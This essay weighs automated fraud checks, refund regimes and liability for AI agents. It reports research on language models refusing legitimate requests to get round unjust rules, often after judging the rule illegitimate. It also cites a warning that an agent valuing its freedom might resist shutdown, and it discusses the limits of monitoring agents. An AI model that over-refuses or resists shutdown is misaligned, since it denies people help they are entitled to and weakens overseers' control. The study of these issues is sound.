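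Friction is also hardest on people with little time or money. A salaried professional can spend an hour at the bank more easily than a cleaner who loses an hour's pay. *Authorised Payment Fraud* (Jones, Kraft and Subramaniam, 2026), a guide for policymakers from the British security think tank RUSI, warns that fraud controls can exclude honest customers whose behaviour resembles that of money mules, who move stolen money for criminals. It also notes that badly designed awareness campaigns can discourage people from using the formal financial system at all.

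The rule a check enforces may itself be wrong. Until Congress banned the practice in 1974, American lenders often refused a married woman credit unless her husband signed too. A loan officer who applied that rule without exception did women more harm than a careless one would have. Patients had a similar complaint when pharmacies refused them pain medicine they needed. On this view, anyone who wants to keep a check should have to show that it prevents more harm than it causes, which few institutions have tried to do.

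That is a good argument against many checks, including some that this comparison would remove. It is weaker where a single failure could ruin or kill someone, because waiting for proof may do more harm than the friction does. Automation also doesn't guarantee fairness. Software that learns from biased refusals can repeat them, and it will apply a bad rule to everyone unless someone builds in a way to make exceptions.

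### Language models and unjust rules

People have sometimes softened bad rules by ignoring violations. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested in *Blind Refusal* whether language models would help users get round rules that don't deserve obedience. They used a model to write 1,290 requests about rules from 19 kinds of authority, including governments, landlords, employers and families. In most of the requests, the authority had no right to make the rule, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. One example was a housing policy that discriminated against families. The other requests were controls, in which the rule was fair and a model should refuse.

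The researchers sent these requests to 18 configurations of models from seven families. Another model judged whether each answer gave advice the user could act on, without being told where the answer came from. Two people checked 200 of these judgements and mostly agreed with them.

The models declined to help in 75.4 per cent of 19,430 responses about bad rules. They helped in the other 24.6 per cent, compared with 4.2 per cent for the control requests, so they distinguished between good and bad rules to some extent. In 57.5 per cent of the responses about bad rules, they considered whether the rule deserved to be followed, but they often refused anyway.

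More than half of the requests about bad rules called for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to break into computers, and this may have caused some of the refusals. But the models also declined 59.6 per cent of the requests that didn't call for such knowledge.

A more permissive model wasn't necessarily better at telling bad rules from fair ones. Grok 4 helped most often with requests to evade bad rules, in 58 per cent of cases, but it also helped with a third of the requests to evade fair ones. Models in the GPT-5.4 family helped with no more than 11 per cent of the requests to evade bad rules. An institution that chose between them on refusal rates alone would get either more help with evading fair rules or more refusals to help with bad ones.

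The study counted an answer as declining if it offered sympathy or suggested a lawyer but didn't help the user break the rule. Some people would call that the right answer, at least when a legal challenge could succeed in time. Pattison and colleagues chose only obvious injustices, so the results don't show how models handle disputed rules. They didn't give the requests to human clerks, who might have refused just as often.

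An institution that automates a check should test it with requests that deserve an exception as well as those that deserve refusal. A widow whose late husband was the only person authorised to copy the keys, for example, needs someone who can override the refusal. If the software can't do that, it should pass her request to a person who can.

### Do customers accept a machine that enforces rules?

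*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on how people judge a company that uses AI to enforce ethical rules. In one, 259 people read about an athletic shoe maker that wanted its factories to meet ethical standards. Some read that an AI system checked whether they did, and others that an executive did the checking. On a seven-point scale, people's intention to buy the shoes averaged 4.88 with the AI and 4.53 with the executive. An experiment with 396 students found similar differences for milk and T-shirts.

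The gap was larger in an experiment about a bank, where 299 people rated the AI 5.24 and the executive 4.21. They also suspected the executive more strongly of hidden motives, which the researchers think explains the preference. But when the researchers told another group that the AI or the executive had previously put profit ahead of ethics, the AI's lead stayed about the same. If motives explained the preference, that information should have removed the lead. The test wasn't conclusive, because people still suspected the executive more than the AI.

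In the first four experiments, the executive had a financial reason to relax the rules, so an independent inspector might have done better against the AI. In the final experiment, 302 people directly rated whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical results, on a scale from 0 for the human to 100 for the AI. The average was 34.5 for deciding what the rules should be and 46.9 for enforcing existing rules, so people favoured the human for both, though only slightly for enforcement.

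These people were judging a company from outside, and a customer whose payment the software has just stopped may feel differently. The results give some support to letting software apply settled rules and leaving disputed cases to a person, but they don't show that the software would enforce the rules well.

### Ways to rebuild a lost refusal

An institution that has already automated a check can restore parts of it without bringing back the old job. The RUSI guide draws on published research and interviews with 36 people in 13 countries to describe 15 kinds of measures against authorised payment fraud. Jones and colleagues deliberately don't judge how well each measure works, because results depend heavily on local conditions. The guide is better evidence of what countries have tried than of what works.

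Mexico and Brazil have introduced cooling-off periods, which set a minimum wait between adding a new payee and making the first transfer. The wait gives the customer time to think or ask someone, and it costs the bank little. The best experimental support described here is the study by Akesson and colleagues, in which the exit buttons in a mock banking app roughly halved the share of participants who paid a fraudster. But those participants chose to pause, so a compulsory wait may work differently. It also delays a customer who needs to pay a plumber tonight. Some measures are optional, which avoids that problem, but they may mainly attract people who are already careful.

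When a supplier emails new bank details, an employee can confirm them by calling the supplier on a number the company already had. This works well when someone is impersonating the supplier, because the impostor doesn't control the old number. A bank's call to a customer does less if she has met the fraudster and believes him, since she will confirm the payment, so the bank also has to ask about the story he told her. No study described in this report has measured how much fraud such calls prevent.

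A payee name check also tests a claim against a separate source. According to the RUSI guide, early British data suggest that it reduced some types of fraud at the banks that adopted it first, but there is little evidence that it reduces fraud across the whole system. With newer technology, a bank can detect whether a customer is on the phone while paying, whether the call was incoming and how long it has lasted. The guide reports that this makes risk assessments much more accurate. The bank regains a warning sign that the teller could see when the man at her counter kept glancing at his phone, but someone still has to act on it.

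**A second approver.** If two people each miss 20 per cent of wrongful requests and judge independently, both will miss only 4 per cent, but that rises to 20 per cent if the second simply trusts the first. In practice the rate can be closer to 20 per cent, as the notaries in the robo-signing affair showed. Many of the shops in Bailey and DeLiema's gift card study required a manager's approval, yet the shops' measures would have stopped few frauds. A second approver is most useful if she sees the original request, doesn't work for the person making it and loses nothing by refusing.

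A duty to report can help the next gatekeeper, even when the report comes too late to stop the payment. Several countries keep shared databases so that a fraudster whom one company has identified can't simply move to another. In a South African trial, banks put staff in a joint crisis room to trace stolen money, and recoveries rose by 30 to 40 per cent. The published account has no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed.

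Reports can also harm innocent people. Jones and colleagues want anyone listed on a database by mistake to be able to challenge the entry, and they warn that criminals file false reports too. Companies may hesitate to share information because they fear breaking privacy law. New Zealand has created legal protection for banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms that share data on scams.

**A named person able to stop the transaction** comes closest to restoring what the institution lost. That person needs the authority to stop a payment, enough time to ask questions and protection from a manager who wants it to go through. The bank manager in Columbus had all of these, and the BankSafe study suggests that training such staff helps, but neither the Columbus case nor the study isolates the effect of naming one person. If the named person is away, the request should wait or go to a deputy.

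These measures can be combined. A bank might hold a large first payment to a new payee overnight and call the customer in the meantime. If the bank delays the payment but doesn't call, the fraudster may call the customer instead.

### Who pays when a check fails

Countries differ widely in how much of the loss they make institutions bear, and so in how much reason they give them to rebuild their checks:

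| Country | Who bears the loss when a deceived customer pays | Results so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | Usually the banks, within limits | Most victims covered by the rules get their money back, but losses rose in early 2026 |
| Australia | The customer, unless a company failed in its duties | Too early to tell |
| United States | Usually the customer | No national measure of how much banks refund or prevent |

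Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most consumers tricked by a fraudster into making a domestic bank transfer. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. The limit was initially £85,000 per claim, and a bank can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. Making the receiving bank pay half gives it a reason to look for criminals among its own account holders, which the victim's bank can't do.

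The Payment Systems Regulator reported that banks returned 86 per cent of the money lost in covered cases in the first three months. Jones and colleagues find no sign in Britain so far that people are inventing frauds to claim refunds, which critics had feared.

Whether the rules have reduced fraud is less clear. UK Finance put losses from authorised payment fraud at £316 million in the first half of 2026, up 22 per cent on a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Unauthorised fraud fell by 2 per cent. The 22 per cent rise implies authorised losses of about £259 million in the first half of 2025. Subtracting that from UK Finance's total for 2025 leaves about £317 million for the second half, so losses may have levelled off since the summer of 2025. Refunds don't lower these totals, because they only change who bears a loss after it has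 happened. Losses might have risen faster without the rules, but the national figures can't show that.

Banks argue that they are paying for other companies' failures. Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026) cites UK Finance's claim that two-thirds of authorised payment scams begin on technology platforms. The banks would save money if platforms shared the cost, but their argument is reasonable, because a platform that removes one fraudulent advertisement may protect hundreds of people, whereas a bank has to catch each payment separately.

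Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, a law passed in 2025, requires platforms and telecoms companies, as well as banks, to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, respond to and report scams. They face civil penalties of up to 50 million Australian dollars if they don't. Victims can seek compensation from a company that broke its duties, but refunds aren't automatic. The government was still consulting on detailed industry codes in November 2025.

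The Australian approach covers companies that British refund rules leave out. But a victim has to show that a company failed to take reasonable steps, which is much harder than showing that a fraud took place. The Australian regulator's 2023 review found that customers bore nearly all scam losses, which provides a baseline for judging the law.

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act protects consumers when someone else makes an electronic payment from their account without permission. It generally doesn't require a refund when a scammer tricks the customer into making the payment. State hold laws allow many banks to delay such a payment, but a bank that lets it go through usually bears none of the loss. This may help explain why so many banks rarely use those laws.

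Victims' actions may also affect what they recover. PYMNTS's *42% of Scam Victims Who Report to Banks Recover Every Dollar* (2026) reports a recovery rate 22 percentage points higher for people who told their bank than for those who reported elsewhere. The difference may not come from the report, because people who go to their bank may have noticed the fraud sooner or paid in a way that was easier to reverse.

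Refund rules can also lead banks to refuse too many payments, since delaying a legitimate payment costs them little. A regulator could partly correct this by making banks publish how many legitimate payments they stop and how long they hold them.

### Why penalties don't carry over to AI agents

A pharmacist who fills prescriptions she knows are improper can lose her licence or go to prison. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) argues that the usual ways to control human agents, including pay, supervision and punishment, may not work on artificial ones. An AI agent has no salary or career to lose, so a fine or a prison sentence wouldn't deter it as it would a person.

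A developer could try to make an agent value its own money or freedom. Kolt warns that this might make things worse, because an agent with its own money to protect would have a conflict of interest with the person it works for, and one that valued its freedom might resist being switched off. Many failures have nothing to do with motive. An agent that pays a false invoice because it can't recognize it as false needs better information or training, which punishment wouldn't provide.

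Supervision has limits too. People can't follow every step of an agent that works much faster than they do, and checking everything would defeat the purpose of using it. Other AI systems can do some of the monitoring, but they may share its weaknesses. Developers can build agents to keep a detailed record of what they do, which is an advantage over human employees. Kolt also discusses proposals for identifiers that would show when an agent is involved in a transaction.

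The law therefore has to put the penalties on people and companies. Kolt notes that several of them may share responsibility for one agent, and each can blame the others or the agent's independence. Under ordinary agency law, a principal's liability for an agent's wrongdoing often depends on how much control the principal had, so a company might escape liability by giving its AI agent more freedom. A better rule would hold the company responsible for deciding to give the agent that freedom.

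One way to divide the duties is to ask who could have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost, as Kraakman did for human gatekeepers. Suppose a finance director tells his company's AI agent to pay a supplier that doesn't exist. Using software to carry out a dishonest instruction shouldn't reduce his guilt. The company deployed the agent and knows which suppliers are new, so it could have a duty to limit what the agent may pay, require a second approver for new suppliers, keep records and test whether the agent refuses such instructions.

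The developer can't know this company's suppliers, but it can see how the model behaves across many customers. It could be required to test refusals before release, publish the results, correct errors that every copy shares, and give customers the records and controls they need to stop the agent. A small company can't inspect a model's training, so it would be unfair to make it pay for a fault that only the developer could have found. Utah has already moved in this direction by forbidding Nolla to disclaim liability for harm caused by its prescribing system.

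Dividing duties this way works less well when the principal is the wrongdoer and runs the agent himself, like the owner of the building firm. The agent's developer or supplier would then have to bear the duty to refuse, and the bank that receives the owner's loan application would still need its own check.
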